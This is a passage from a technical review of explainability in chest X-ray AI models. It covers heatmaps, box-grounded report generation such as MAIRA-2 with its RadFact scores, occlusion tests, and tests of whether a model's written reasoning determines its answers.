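RadZero's lead over CARZero on ChestX-Det10 comes from its higher resolution, since it did no better than CARZero at 224 pixels. On MS-CXR it was ahead at both resolutions, although that test has only 167 films and its boxes are often large. RadZero is poor at outlining a pneumothorax. Even with the threshold that gave the best result, its Dice score was 17.1%, compared with 30.5% for a model trained on outlines.

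We have stronger reason to consider RadZero's maps faithful than those of most models in this report, because RadZero computes its score from a sum weighted by the similarities on the map. If one patch has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the sentence and the others have 0.1, the first patch gets about 300 times the weight of any other at RadZero's initial setting of $\tau=0.07$.

That may still not be enough for a small finding. At 518 pixels, the matching patch gets only about 18% of the total weight, and the other 1,368 patches share the rest. This is consistent with one of the model's failures, in which it highlighted small calcifications correctly but gave the sentence a score of only 0.45. Park and colleagues also attribute this failure to the weighted sum. In such a case, the map is a better guide to the finding than the score.

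The weighted sum also includes a summary vector for the whole film, which has no position and so doesn't appear on the map. Publishing this vector's weight with each map would show how much of the score the map doesn't account for. The patch vectors also carry information from other parts of the film, as in other transformers.

In another example, RadZero's region for "pneumothorax" included a chest tube that radiologists hadn't marked. Park and colleagues describe this as a reasonable association and a clinically relevant feature. It looks more like the shortcut Boecking and colleagues warned about, because a tube shows that the patient was treated, but the air may already be gone. If the map is faithful, it is useful because it reveals this shortcut. Using RadEdit to remove the pneumothorax but leave the tube would show how much the score depends on each.

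### Training on boxes

PatchCLIP adds the location of the finding, which local alignment lacks. Bhat and colleagues first trained it on films with reports, then fine-tuned it on the radiologists' boxes in VinDr-CXR. They lay a 16 × 16 grid over each film and label a patch positive if the finding covers more than 10% of it. Training then pulls each positive patch towards the name of the finding and every other patch towards "No Finding". A further loss matches the finding with a combination of the patches inside the box and their positions.

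The 10% rule can mislabel patches that contain small findings. On a film 40 cm wide, a square box must be about 8 mm across to cover 10% of a patch. The box around a 5 mm nodule covers at most 4%, so training would teach the model to label that patch "No Finding". Bhat and colleagues report that PatchCLIP often misses findings smaller than a patch, such as calcifications and small nodules.

The boxes help a lot with larger findings. PatchCLIP found 86.2% of the marked findings on VinDr-CXR, averaged over nine types, with an average of 0.5 false alarms per film. Grounding DINO, a general model that detects objects from a text description, found 60.7% under a similar rule. A commercial detector scored 78.8% under a stricter rule, which required its boxes to have an IoU of at least 40% with the radiologist's, whereas PatchCLIP only had to place the centre of its region close enough to the centre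 of the box. The result for pneumothorax, 92.8%, is based on only 18 films.

PatchCLIP needed surprisingly few boxes. Its average score on the eight findings tested with both the full training data and a tenth of it fell only from 84.5% to 81.7% with the smaller set. A hospital or company with a large archive of reports might get useful localization from a modest annotation project, at least for findings that are large and common.

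The patch map detects findings well but doesn't necessarily explain the model's overall classification, which PatchCLIP computes from a separate vector for the whole film. Bhat and colleagues show films on which the patch map marked a finding that the overall classification missed, so the map doesn't explain the negative answer. A developer who wants the map to serve as an explanation could compute the answer from the patch scores, roughly as RadZero does, and then check the result by occlusion.

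### Training on radiologists' gaze

Eye tracking can also provide locations by recording where radiologists look while they dictate. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, used it to train GazeX, a 2-billion-parameter model based on the general model Qwen2-VL. Their data come from REFLACX, a set of 3,032 recordings in which five radiologists read frontal films from MIMIC-CXR.

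For each finding a radiologist mentioned, Lee and colleagues took the points where the radiologist's eyes had rested in the preceding 2.5 seconds. They blurred these points into a heatmap, separated it into clusters and drew a box around the hottest part of each. GazeX learned to predict the clusters from the finding, to follow the order in which the radiologist looked at them, and to restore that order after the clusters were shuffled.

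The training taught GazeX to predict gaze fairly well. Its cluster centres had a correlation of 0.63 with the radiologists', both horizontally and vertically. Qwen2-VL, which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on boxes from the same gaze data, reached 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically. Heatmaps made from GazeX's predicted clusters had an average cosine similarity of 0.872 with the radiologists' maps, while the radiologists' maps had more than 0.9 with each other.

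The similarity scores are less impressive than they look, because the radiologists spent most of their time looking at the middle of the chest regardless of the patient. Comparing GazeX's map with a radiologist's map for another patient with the same finding would show how much of the 0.872 similarity is specific to the individual film.

Radiologists' gaze also covers areas outside the finding itself. After looking at an opacity at the base of the left lung, for example, they often check the same place on the right. That comparison may be part of the reason for the diagnosis, so a faithful account of how they read the film should include it. But these extra areas make gaze a poor substitute for a box drawn around the finding, and Lee and colleagues found that GazeX tends to mark wider areas than the radiologists' boxes.

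None of this shows that GazeX's answers depend on the regions it predicts. Lee and colleagues describe training the model to output gaze locations, much as other models output boxes. It could learn to do this well and still base its answers on something else.

Some evidence suggests that gaze training changes more than what the model displays. Removing any of the three training tasks made GazeX worse at identifying findings. The tasks may have taught it to use the right regions, or it may have benefited from extra practice at linking findings with anatomy. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement with gaze and boxes, but these measures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

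Gaze training has made the model's explanations more plausible, but it is not yet known whether it has made them more faithful. A fair test would take the same base model with and without gaze training, hide the region where radiologists looked on each film, and compare the effect with that of hiding an equally large region elsewhere. If gaze training made the model depend more on the right region, the difference between the two effects should be larger in the gaze-trained version. Using the radiologists' recorded gaze, rather than the gaze each version predicts, would keep the comparison from depending on how well each one predicts it.

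Training explanations to look human can hide what a model relies on, unless the explanations are also tested for faithfulness. If a model relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, a heatmap that wasn't trained to look human might reveal this. After training on radiologists' gaze, the model could display a convincing path over the lungs and heart while still relying on the marker, and the radiologist would lose a warning sign.

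## Reports in which each finding carries a box

GazeX learned to output where radiologists look, while other models learn to output boxes as part of the report. In 2024, *MAIRA-2* introduced a Microsoft model of the same name. As far as its developers knew, it was the first to write the whole findings section of a chest X-ray report with a box for each finding that has a location. Later work still uses it as the baseline.

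### How MAIRA-2 writes a box

MAIRA-2 needs only the current frontal film, but it can also take a lateral film (from the side), the previous frontal film and the previous report. It can also take three short sections of the current report, which give the reason for the examination, the technique, and the earlier studies the radiologist had for comparison.

The software scales and crops each image to 518 × 518 pixels. An image encoder, RAD-DINO, divides it into a 37 × 37 grid of patches, which gives 1,369 image tokens. A small adapter converts these for Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. With all three images, Vicuna receives 4,107 image tokens along with the text.

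To let the model write locations, the developers added 200 coordinate tokens to its vocabulary, 100 for horizontal positions and 100 for vertical ones. On a film 40 cm wide, neighboring horizontal positions are 4 mm apart. After a sentence such as "There is a small left pleural effusion", the model generates four of these tokens, two each for the top-left and bottom-right corners of the box. It can add more boxes to the same sentence, and a sentence such as "There is no pneumothorax" should get none.

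The model generates each word and each coordinate based on everything that comes before it. It finishes a sentence before it generates the first coordinate of the accompanying box, so the box can affect later sentences but not the one it accompanies.

Only 14% of the 510,848 training examples are grounded reports. Nearly all the rest are ordinary reports without boxes, and 817 are single phrases with boxes from MS-CXR. Most of the grounded reports come from a private collection from US hospitals, and 3,183 come from PadChest-GR. In the private collection, 60,463 examples follow early annotation guidelines that produced fewer and larger boxes. Another 8,580, which the developers call GR-Bench, follow the final guidelines.

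### Scoring the text and the boxes

The developers also created RadFact, a set of scores for grounded reports. It compares the model's report with the radiologist's one sentence at a time, using a language model (Llama 3 70B) to judge whether each sentence follows from the other report. In the developers' test, 92% of these judgments were correct. RadFact has three precision scores:

- Logical precision is the share of the model's sentences that follow from the radiologist's report.
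- Grounding precision considers only the correct sentences that have boxes, and gives the share whose boxes are in the right place.
- Spatial precision is the share of all sentences with boxes that are both correct and in the right place.

A sentence's boxes count as correctly placed if at least half of their area lies inside the radiologist's boxes for the matching finding. Each score also has a recall version, which measures whether the model's report covers the radiologist's sentences.

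Suppose a model writes these four sentences:

| Model's sentence | Follows from the radiologist's report | Share of model's box inside radiologist's | Share of radiologist's box inside model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart is enlarged. | Yes | 80% | 90% |
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | Yes | 30% | 100% |
| There is a nodule in the right upper lung. | No | – | – |
| There is no pneumothorax. | Yes | No box | No box |

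Three of the four sentences are correct, so logical precision is 75%. Two of the correct sentences have boxes, but only the box for the heart is in the right place, so grounding precision is 50%. Three sentences have boxes, and only one of them is correct and has its box in the right place, so spatial precision is 33%.

If the radiologist's report also has four sentences, with a boxed rib fracture in place of the nodule, logical recall is again 75%. Grounding recall is 100% because the model's boxes cover most of both matching reference boxes. Spatial recall is 67%. The model's effusion box is much too large, which lowers precision but not recall.

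The scores are related by

$$\text{spatial precision}=\text{grounding precision}\times\text{share of boxed sentences that are correct}$$

In the example, this is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

### MAIRA-2's results

The table gives MAIRA-2's scores in percent:

| Score | GR-Bench, precision | GR-Bench, recall | PadChest-GR, precision | PadChest-GR, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 74.1 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 51.4 |
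| Grounding | 68.8 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |
| Spatial | 33.5 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 23.8 |

The grounding precision of 80.2% on PadChest-GR excludes every incorrect sentence, and only 56.0% of the model's sentences were correct.

Sentences with boxes did even worse. Dividing spatial precision by grounding precision shows that only about 46% of them were correct on PadChest-GR and 49% on GR-Bench. Out of 100 boxed sentences on PadChest-GR, roughly 54 made a claim that the radiologist's report didn't support, 9 were correct but had a misplaced box, and 37 were right in both respects. The overall logical precision is higher, probably because sentences about absent findings are easier to get right. RadFact is also strict, and can reject a sentence that correctly reports a pneumothorax but wrongly describes how it has changed.

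The same division for recall shows that the model correctly reported about 38% of the boxed findings in the radiologists' reports on GR-Bench and 31% on PadChest-GR.

On GR-Bench, grounding recall is much higher than grounding precision, as with the oversized effusion box in the example. MAIRA-2 may have learned to draw large boxes from the early annotations, which outnumber the GR-Bench training examples by seven to one.

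Grounding precision can rise when the reports get worse. When the developers trained an earlier version of MAIRA-2 without the ordinary reports, its logical precision on GR-Bench fell from 73.5% to 68.9%, while its grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. They also tested the boxes separately by giving the model the radiologist's sentences and asking it only to add the boxes. The average IoU on this test fell slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%, so the model had not become better at drawing boxes. Its grounding precision probably rose because it wrote fewer correct sentences, and those described findings that were easier to locate.

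### Phrases with no box or several

Older phrase-grounding models always draw exactly one box, even for "no pneumothorax". *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) introduced MedGrounder, which can return no box, one box or several for a phrase. It takes a film and a phrase as input and doesn't write reports itself. For each phrase it produces five candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. The software keeps those that score above 0.8 and merges any that overlap.

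Zhang and colleagues first trained MedGrounder on the report sentences and anatomy boxes in Chest ImaGenome. They removed the boxes for the many sentences that describe normal findings, and used a language model to keep only the most specific regions for the rest. This cut the number of boxes from 2.4 million to about 427,000. MedGrounder drew a box for every PadChest-GR phrase that should have had none when it was trained on the original data, but left 86.5% of these phrases without a box after training on the cleaned data.

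They then fine-tuned it on 7,315 phrases that radiologists had annotated, about a tenth of the number used for MAIRA-2. The table shows the percentage of PadChest-GR phrases for which each model drew the right number of boxes, each with an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Model | No box needed | One box needed | Several boxes needed | All phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransVG (always draws one box) | 0 | 54.4 | 0 | 25.3 |
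| MAIRA-2 | 91.0 | 45.8 | 14.9 | 60.7 |
| MedGrounder | 89.7 | 47.6 | 24.5 | 62.2 |

A model that never drew a box would score 41% on all phrases, because 874 of the 2,112 need none. On the phrases that need boxes, MedGrounder and TransVG were each right about 43% of the time and MAIRA-2 about 39%. MedGrounder's main advantages are that it can leave a phrase without a box and handles multiple boxes better. The test is demanding, since the median IoU between two radiologists' boxes on this dataset was only 0.53.

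These models learn, in part, how a dataset's annotators draw boxes. When Zhang and colleagues added PadChest-GR to MedGrounder's MS-CXR training data, the share of pleural effusions it boxed correctly in MS-CXR fell from 50.0% to 14.3%. The two datasets' annotators tend to place effusion boxes differently. The MS-CXR test set has only 176 phrases in total, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Later report models

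*CURE* (Messina, Villa and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned MedGemma-4B to write grounded reports, with extra training on the tasks and regions where it made the most errors. On PadChest-GR, the fine-tuned model's average IoU was 0.265 and MAIRA-2's was 0.256, a difference within the margin of error. Its text identified findings less accurately than MAIRA-2's, with an F1 score of 0.507 against 0.591. On VinDr-CXR, which was not used to train CURE, its boxes were better than MAIRA-2's (0.262 against 0.217), but its text was again less accurate.

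Other models have improved the text more clearly than the boxes. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) compares MAIRA-2 with a successor, MAIRA-X, on 40,000 studies from the Mayo Clinic. The F1 score for 14 types of finding was 51.5% for MAIRA-2 and 63.2% for MAIRA-X, but this score measures only the text. *GRCD* (2026) describes a model that reports changes between two films and includes boxes in its sentences. Its main scores also measure only the text, not the position of the boxes.

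### The case for boxes

The MAIRA-2 paper argues that a draft report has to be easy to verify. A box lets a radiologist go straight to where the model reports a nodule and check whether there is one. The paper suggests that this could speed up review and make reports more useful to other clinicians and to patients. According to the user research it cites, radiologists can usually find an abnormality from a description such as "left lung consolidation", but have more difficulty when it is small, overlaps another structure or falls outside their main area of expertise.

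This argument is sound but limited. It holds even if the box doesn't show what the model used, because a reader who sees a box in the wrong place, or around a patch of lung where the finding is absent, has good reason to doubt the sentence.

But a finding that the model missed has no box, so a reader who checks only the boxes would overlook it. A thoracic radiologist who reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's reports accepted 123 of 135 sentences, and 15 of the 25 errors were omissions.

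The claim about speed also needs testing. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIVE, a model that inspects boxed regions of the chest and interprets them before writing the report. Reviewers identified more of the faulty reports when they could see these steps, but they also took longer. The steps contain written reasoning as well as boxes, so the result doesn't show the effect of boxes alone.

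### Whether the box shows the evidence

Zhang and colleagues describe the boxes attached to a sentence in a grounded report as marking "the image regions supporting that sentence". Those regions can support the sentence for a reader checking the report, but saying that the model wrote the sentence because of what the boxes contain is a stronger claim.

MAIRA-2's box and sentence come from the same network and the same image tokens, so they may often depend on the same part of the film. But the model can draw boxes for sentences it didn't write. When the developers gave it radiologists' sentences from GR-Bench, its boxes covered 84.1% of the marked area, and 68.7% of the area inside its boxes was correct. Drawing a good box therefore requires only a sentence and a film. A model could write "left pleural effusion" because the previous report mentioned one, then find the effusion on the film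 and box it correctly.

A separate model can do the same job. Zhang and colleagues had MAIRA-2 write reports without boxes and then used MedGrounder to add them. The table gives RadFact F1 scores in percent for 915 PadChest-GR studies:

| System | Logical | Grounding | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 writes the text and boxes | 53.9 | 77.6 | 27.9 |
| MAIRA-2 writes the text, MedGrounder adds boxes | 53.7 | 75.4 | 28.2 |

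MedGrounder has no access to MAIRA-2's internal computation, yet its boxes score about as well as MAIRA-2's own. A high RadFact score therefore can't show that a box marks the part of the image the model based its sentence on.

A hospital could also use this combination to add boxes to any report model without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues paired MedGrounder with CXRMate-RRG24, a much smaller report model, and produced grounded reports 5.5 times as fast as MAIRA-2. On the 38 studies that allowed a fair comparison, this pair had the highest grounding score of the three systems, 97.1%, because its boxes were well placed when the text was right. It had the lowest spatial score, 41.6%, because its text was wrong more often.

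A separate model can also draw a box for a false sentence. In a case study in *VICCA* (2025), the film showed an enlarged heart with mild congestion. Given the phrase "Left-sided Pulmonary Edema", a grounding model still drew a box in the left lung. Its score for that box was 20%, compared with 76% for the correct diagnosis. A confidence score might therefore warn the reader, but MAIRA-2's boxes don't come with one.

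A correctly placed box can accompany a false claim. Messina and colleagues asked MAIRA-2 to locate and describe parts of the chest. In one example, it put the box roughly over the left clavicle but reported a fracture that wasn't there. It reported false abnormalities for about 60% of the clavicles tested, compared with 1% for CURE. The 60% figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary reports, because MAIRA-2 was not trained to describe a region on request. CURE did worse on the heart, with false abnormalities in 25.7% of its descriptions, compared with 2.0% for MAIRA-2.

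Some of the evidence for a finding can also lie outside the film on which its box is drawn. MAIRA-2 draws boxes only on the current frontal film, but small pleural effusions are often easier to see on a lateral film. When the developers removed the lateral film and the technique section from the input of an earlier version, its F1 score for pleural effusion fell from 71.4% to 64.7%. Some of its sentences about effusions must have depended on those inputs, and a box on the frontal film can't show that dependence.

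There is more reason to treat ARIVE's boxes as evidence, because the model chooses a region and receives visual information from it before writing the interpretation, so the region can influence the text. But the benefit of inspecting regions looks small so far. Huang and colleagues measured report quality with GREEN, a score that weighs correct findings against clinically significant errors. ARIVE scored 0.335 when trained only to write reports, 0.314 with written reasoning added and 0.320 with both reasoning and inspected regions. The score reached 0.360 only after further training that rewarded accurate regions, reasoning and reports. A more direct test of whether ARIVE uses the regions would be to give it information from the wrong region and check whether its report changes.

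### Hiding the model's own box

To test whether a sentence depends on the region in its box, researchers can hide that region and run the model again. Suppose MAIRA-2 reports a left pleural effusion and draws a box at the base of the left lung. The tester covers the boxed region on the frontal film, leaves the other inputs unchanged and checks whether the new report still mentions the effusion. The test also needs a control, in which the tester hides a region of the same size elsewhere in the chest.

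If 60% of findings disappeared when their own boxes were hidden and 15% disappeared under the control, the boxes would mark regions that affect the text. If both rates were 15%, the boxes could still help a reader find the abnormality, but there would be no sign that the sentences depended on the boxed regions.

Generating a new report each time a box is covered adds noise, because one different word early on can change the rest of the report. Testers can avoid this by keeping the earlier text fixed and measuring how much less probable the original sentence becomes. However, the earlier text or the previous report may already mention the finding, so they should also repeat the test without those mentions. As with other occlusion tests, it helps to try more than one way of filling the box, and the finding may still be visible outside it.

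No published study appears to have run this test on a radiology report model. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a similar test, but they hid regions that radiologists had boxed, and their models answered yes-or-no questions. *CheXthought* (2026) describes blacking out the region where a disease should appear and counting how often models still report the disease, but that region is not the model's own box. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* asked models to box their evidence and found that the boxes were a poor match for the regions that drove their answers. Those models were not built to write grounded reports, so MAIRA-2 might do better.

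Outside radiology, *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) ran the test on JudiAct, a model that judges whether an input containing an image is a safety risk. Covering JudiAct's own box with grey lowered the probability it assigned to a risk by 7.15 percentage points on average, compared with 0.97 for random boxes of the same size, a difference of 6.18 points (95% interval 2.03 to 10.41). This suggests that the boxes marked regions that affected the judgment, but the main result comes from only 11 cases, and a fall of 7 points may not change the model's decision.

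The same test would be fairly easy to run on MAIRA-2, because the model is public and PadChest-GR already has suitable films. A report with three boxed findings would need six runs, three with a box hidden and three with a control region hidden, or twelve with a second fill. Separate results for correct and incorrect sentences would be especially useful. If a false sentence disappears when its box is hidden, something in that region probably caused the error. If it stays, the cause may be the previous report, another film or a pattern learned in training.

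## Checking whether the written reasoning drove the answer

A model's written reasoning can be medically wrong, have no effect on the answer, or misreport what information the model used from the image. Each of these problems needs its own test, even though written reasoning looks easier to check than a heatmap because a radiologist can read it.

Suppose a model writes "The heart is wider than half the chest" and then answers Yes to a question about cardiomegaly. A radiologist can check the sentence against the film. Testing whether the answer depends on the sentence requires changing the sentence and seeing whether the answer changes. The same approach can test whether the sentence depends on the film, by changing the film and seeing whether the model writes something different.

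### Whether the reasoning is medically right

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) carried out the GPT-4V evaluation mentioned earlier, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They gave the model 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge and asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step, in separate sections. Nine physicians from different specialties then rated the sections, using the journal's explanations as a guide.

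GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference materials. But 35.5% of its correct answers had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of all correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

Some of these flaws may be minor, because the physicians could rate a section "partially correct" for missing a small detail. Only one physician rated each question. When a second physician rated 34 of the cases, the two agreed only moderately on the image descriptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The true rate could be higher than 35.5%, since the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws. The questions cover many specialties, including dermatology and ophthalmology, so the figure isn't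 specific to chest radiographs.

Newer studies mostly classify errors instead of repeating this count. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested leading models on difficult radiology cases. GPT-5 was the most accurate model, at 30%, compared with 83% for radiologists and 45% for trainees. Letting models reason for longer brought negligible gains. The errors it lists include summaries that contradict the model's own findings, which a reader can spot without seeing the image.

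In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists classified 100 wrong answers to questions about brain imaging. In 51% the model had described the image correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion, in 27% it had misread the image, and in 13% it had invented a finding. The remaining 9% came from missing medical knowledge. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4V's main weakness was describing the image, which is compatible with this result because their breakdown covers correct answers. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) also found that reasoning and knowledge errors are more prominent when the answer is wrong. None of these studies reports how often current models give flawed reasoning for correct answers on chest films.

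Such a rate would be hard to measure well, because radiologists' own reasoning varies. *CheXthought* collected 103,592 spoken explanations from 501 radiologists and trainees, who used a cursor to trace the areas they were discussing. In a blinded comparison, their reasoning was more accurate than that of leading models and more closely tied to locations on the image. But by the paper's measure, the explanations agreed with the original report only 29.4% of the time when they mentioned the patient's clinical context, and 24.9% when they didn't. A grader who compares a model's reasoning with a single report will probably reject some sound reasoning.

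The medical accuracy of an explanation is also weak evidence of its faithfulness. A medically wrong description may still faithfully report how the model misread the film. The model may also take its answer from the wording of the question and give a correct, textbook justification for it.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, introduce a test called CoT-Mediate that checks whether the answer depends on the reasoning. It has four steps:

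1. The model receives an image and a question, writes its reasoning and answers.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, changes one clinical detail in the reasoning and records the answer that the edited text implies.
3. The software returns the edited text to the first model with the original image. It does this once as outside evidence and once as the model's own preceding words.
4. The software checks whether the new answer is the one that the edited text implies.

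Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung and the question is "Is the effusion on the left?" The vision-language model writes "There is fluid at the base of the left lung" and answers Yes. GPT-4o-mini then changes "left" to "right" in the written reasoning, so the implied answer becomes No.

The software presents the edited sentence as outside evidence by putting it in a new prompt after the label "Evidence:" and telling the model to base its answer only on that text. It presents the sentence as the model's own words by repeating the original prompt, filling in the reasoning section of the reply with the edited sentence, and letting the model write only the answer. Bhowal and Mahanta call the result faithful mediation if the model now answers No, and decoupled if it still answers Yes.

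The main score is

$$\text{mediation score}=\frac{\text{answers that move to the implied answer}}{\text{questions where the edit implies a different answer}}$$

The model's answer after receiving edited reasoning is compared with its answer after receiving its original reasoning in the same way, because returning even unedited text can change an answer. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.8% when it received its own reasoning as evidence.

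Bhowal and Mahanta tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD, which includes chest films, head CT and MRI, and abdominal CT. About half the questions were closed, mostly yes-or-no, and the scores below cover only those. As a control, they also gave each model back a paraphrase that kept every clinical fact. This changed at most 3.3% of answers, so rewording alone can't explain the results.

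The table gives mediation scores in percent for all edits and for five of the types of detail:

| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med, as evidence | LLaVA-Med, as own words | MedGemma, as evidence | MedGemma, as own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 33.3 | 73.5 | 55.9 | 61.6 |
| Presence or absence | 42.4 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Size | 17.5 | 72.5 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Location | 28.6 | 54.5 | 47.2 | 42.1 |
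| Density | 23.5 | 47.1 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| Laterality | 3.4 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |

LLaVA-Med's answers look mostly independent of its reasoning under one method and mostly dependent on it under the other, so anyone who reports such a score has to say how the text was returned to the model. Bhowal and Mahanta attribute the gap to the position of the text, but one prompt also tells the model to use only the evidence, while the other tells it to reason only from the image. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of position. Surprisingly, LLaVA-Med followed the text less often when told to rely on it.

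They also conclude that returning the text as evidence gives a lower bound on how much the answer depends on the reasoning. That holds for the two models' overall scores, but not for MedGemma's location edits, where the score was higher when the text was returned as evidence.

### Why laterality scores are hard to interpret

Bhowal and Mahanta describe laterality as the detail that both models track least, whichever way the text is returned. Their figures support this in three of the four cases, but when MedGemma received the text as its own words, it followed edits to laterality more often than edits to location or density. The counts are also small. LLaVA-Med's two laterality scores correspond to 1 and 5 answers out of 29, and MedGemma's to 10 and 18 out of 38.

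A low score can mean several things. The model's answer may depend little on the word "left" in its reasoning, which would be a serious fault in a system that could contribute to surgery on the wrong side. Alternatively, the model may have used the film, which shows the fluid on the left, to override the false sentence. A radiologist would want that correction, but the test counts it as decoupled.

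The implied answer could also be wrong. If the question is only "Is there an effusion?", changing the fluid's location from left to right in the reasoning doesn't change the correct answer, which is still Yes. GPT-4o-mini should exclude such a case, but no clinician checked its edits or implied answers. A radiologist could quickly review the 29 and 38 laterality edits. Repeating the test on those edits with a blank image would then show whether the film had kept the answers from changing.

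### When the text overrules the film

In the effusion example, the film still shows fluid on the left when the model answers No. The text therefore affected the answer, but a false sentence also overrode correct visual evidence. A high mediation score does not prove visual reasoning, since a model that never used the image could score 100%.

In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, every answer LLaVA-Med-7B gave was Yes, whatever the film showed. In this study, LLaVA-Med scores higher than the other model when the edited text is presented as its own words. Although the questions and prompts differ between the studies, there is little reason to take its 73.5% as a sign that it reasons from images.

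LLaVA-Med's reasoning is very short, averaging 10.7 words on closed questions. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, a sentence such as "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image" already states the answer, so changing it amounts to giving the model a different answer to copy. About 60% of the edits to LLaVA-Med's reasoning in this version of the test changed whether something was described as present or absent.

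LLaVA-Med didn't put its reasoning in the requested format either, so the software had to separate the answer from the justification. Some of those justifications may have come after the answer and so could not have caused it. The test shows that text placed before LLaVA-Med's answer can influence it, but not that such text influenced the original answer.

Bhowal and Mahanta also replaced the image with a plain grey one while giving the edited text as evidence. The share of answers that changed rose from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med and from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma. The real image must therefore have kept some of MedGemma's answers from following the false text. Bhowal and Mahanta take LLaVA-Med's smaller rise as a sign that its answers retain more visual information. It seems more natural to take it as a sign that they retain less, because removing an image makes little difference when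 the model hardly uses it.

LLaVA-Med kept 61.3% of its answers even when given a grey image and a text that implied the opposite. Neither the film nor the edited detail can explain those answers, so they probably came from the wording of the question or a default answer. A "decoupled" result is therefore weak evidence that a model used the film.

On yes-or-no questions, MedGemma's accuracy was 71.8% when it was given its original reasoning as evidence and 47.6% when that reasoning was edited to be false. Of the 374 answers it had right, 172 became wrong. This was partly because the prompt told it to rely only on the text. Without that instruction, the share of changed answers fell from 55.9% to 46.9%, so MedGemma still often followed the text.

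### Labels for the same text

A model might follow the edited text because it trusts the supposed source. To test this, Bhowal and Mahanta kept the text identical, removed the instruction to rely on it, and changed only the label. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed:

| Label | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4 | 45.9 |
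| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8 | 46.1 |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3 | 42.5 |

MedGemma followed text labelled as a senior radiologist's 3.6 points more often than text labelled as a student's, a statistically reliable difference. LLaVA-Med treated the two about the same. It was much less likely to follow text labelled as its own earlier finding, which Bhowal and Mahanta interpret as a form of self-checking. Both human labels also lowered the rate by more than 11 points compared with the label "Evidence", so naming any source seems to make LLaVA-Med less likely to follow the text. Bhowal and Mahanta instead attribute the whole spread in LLaVA-Med's results to the label marking the text as its own finding.

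These results suggest that when software summarizes earlier steps of a conversation for the model, a summary that begins "you previously found" may affect the answer quite differently from the same words in the model's own reasoning. But the evidence comes from two small models that behaved differently from each other.

### Separating the film from the text

A fuller test would vary both the film and the reasoning. Let $p(x,r)$ be the probability that the model answers Yes when it has film $x$ and reasoning $r$. Take a film $x_1$ with a left effusion and a film $x_0$ without one, along with the reasoning the model wrote for each, $r_1$ and $r_0$. Then

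$$\text{effect of the text}=p(x_1,r_1)-p(x_1,r_0)$$

$$\text{direct effect of the film}=p(x_1,r_1)-p(x_0,r_1)$$

Suppose the model answers Yes with a probability of 0.95 given the film $x_1$ and the reasoning $r_1$. Replacing only the reasoning lowers this to 0.15, and replacing only the film lowers it to 0.90. The reasoning has an effect of 0.80, while the film has a direct effect of 0.05.

This would be fine if the film determined what the model wrote, which the tester can check by comparing $r_1$ with $r_0$. If the model wrote about fluid on the left for both films, its reasoning did not come from the image. If it described each film correctly, the image probably influenced the answer through the reasoning. The films from the opposite-label swaps described earlier would suit this test. It needs only a few more runs per question than CoT-Mediate.

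### Changing what the model says it saw

Researchers can test whether the reasoning reports the visual evidence correctly by editing the part of the image that the model cites. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automate this test for everyday photographs in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They ask a vision-language model a question about an image, then ask what in the image led to its answer. A language model picks out the visual features in that explanation, and an image editor changes them. The vision-language model then answers the same question about the edited image and explains its new answer.

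A language model scores the new answer and the new explanation separately, giving each a 1 if it fits the edit and a 0 if it doesn't. The final score is the product of the two, so the vision-language model must pass both. If it answers that a heart is enlarged and cites the wide outline, and the editor then narrows the heart to a normal width, it should change its answer and stop citing a wide outline.

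Across 120 questions, the average score ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of Gemini's lead may come from the judge, which was another Gemini model. When a Qwen model replaced it as judge and also chose the edits, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.555, about the same as the next-best models had scored under the original judge.

Requiring a new answer after every edit would be too strict, because a model may have more than one good reason for its answer. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, allows for this. In its example, a model recognizes a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield. If the editor removes the headlights, the model may still answer "car", but it must not cite the headlights again.

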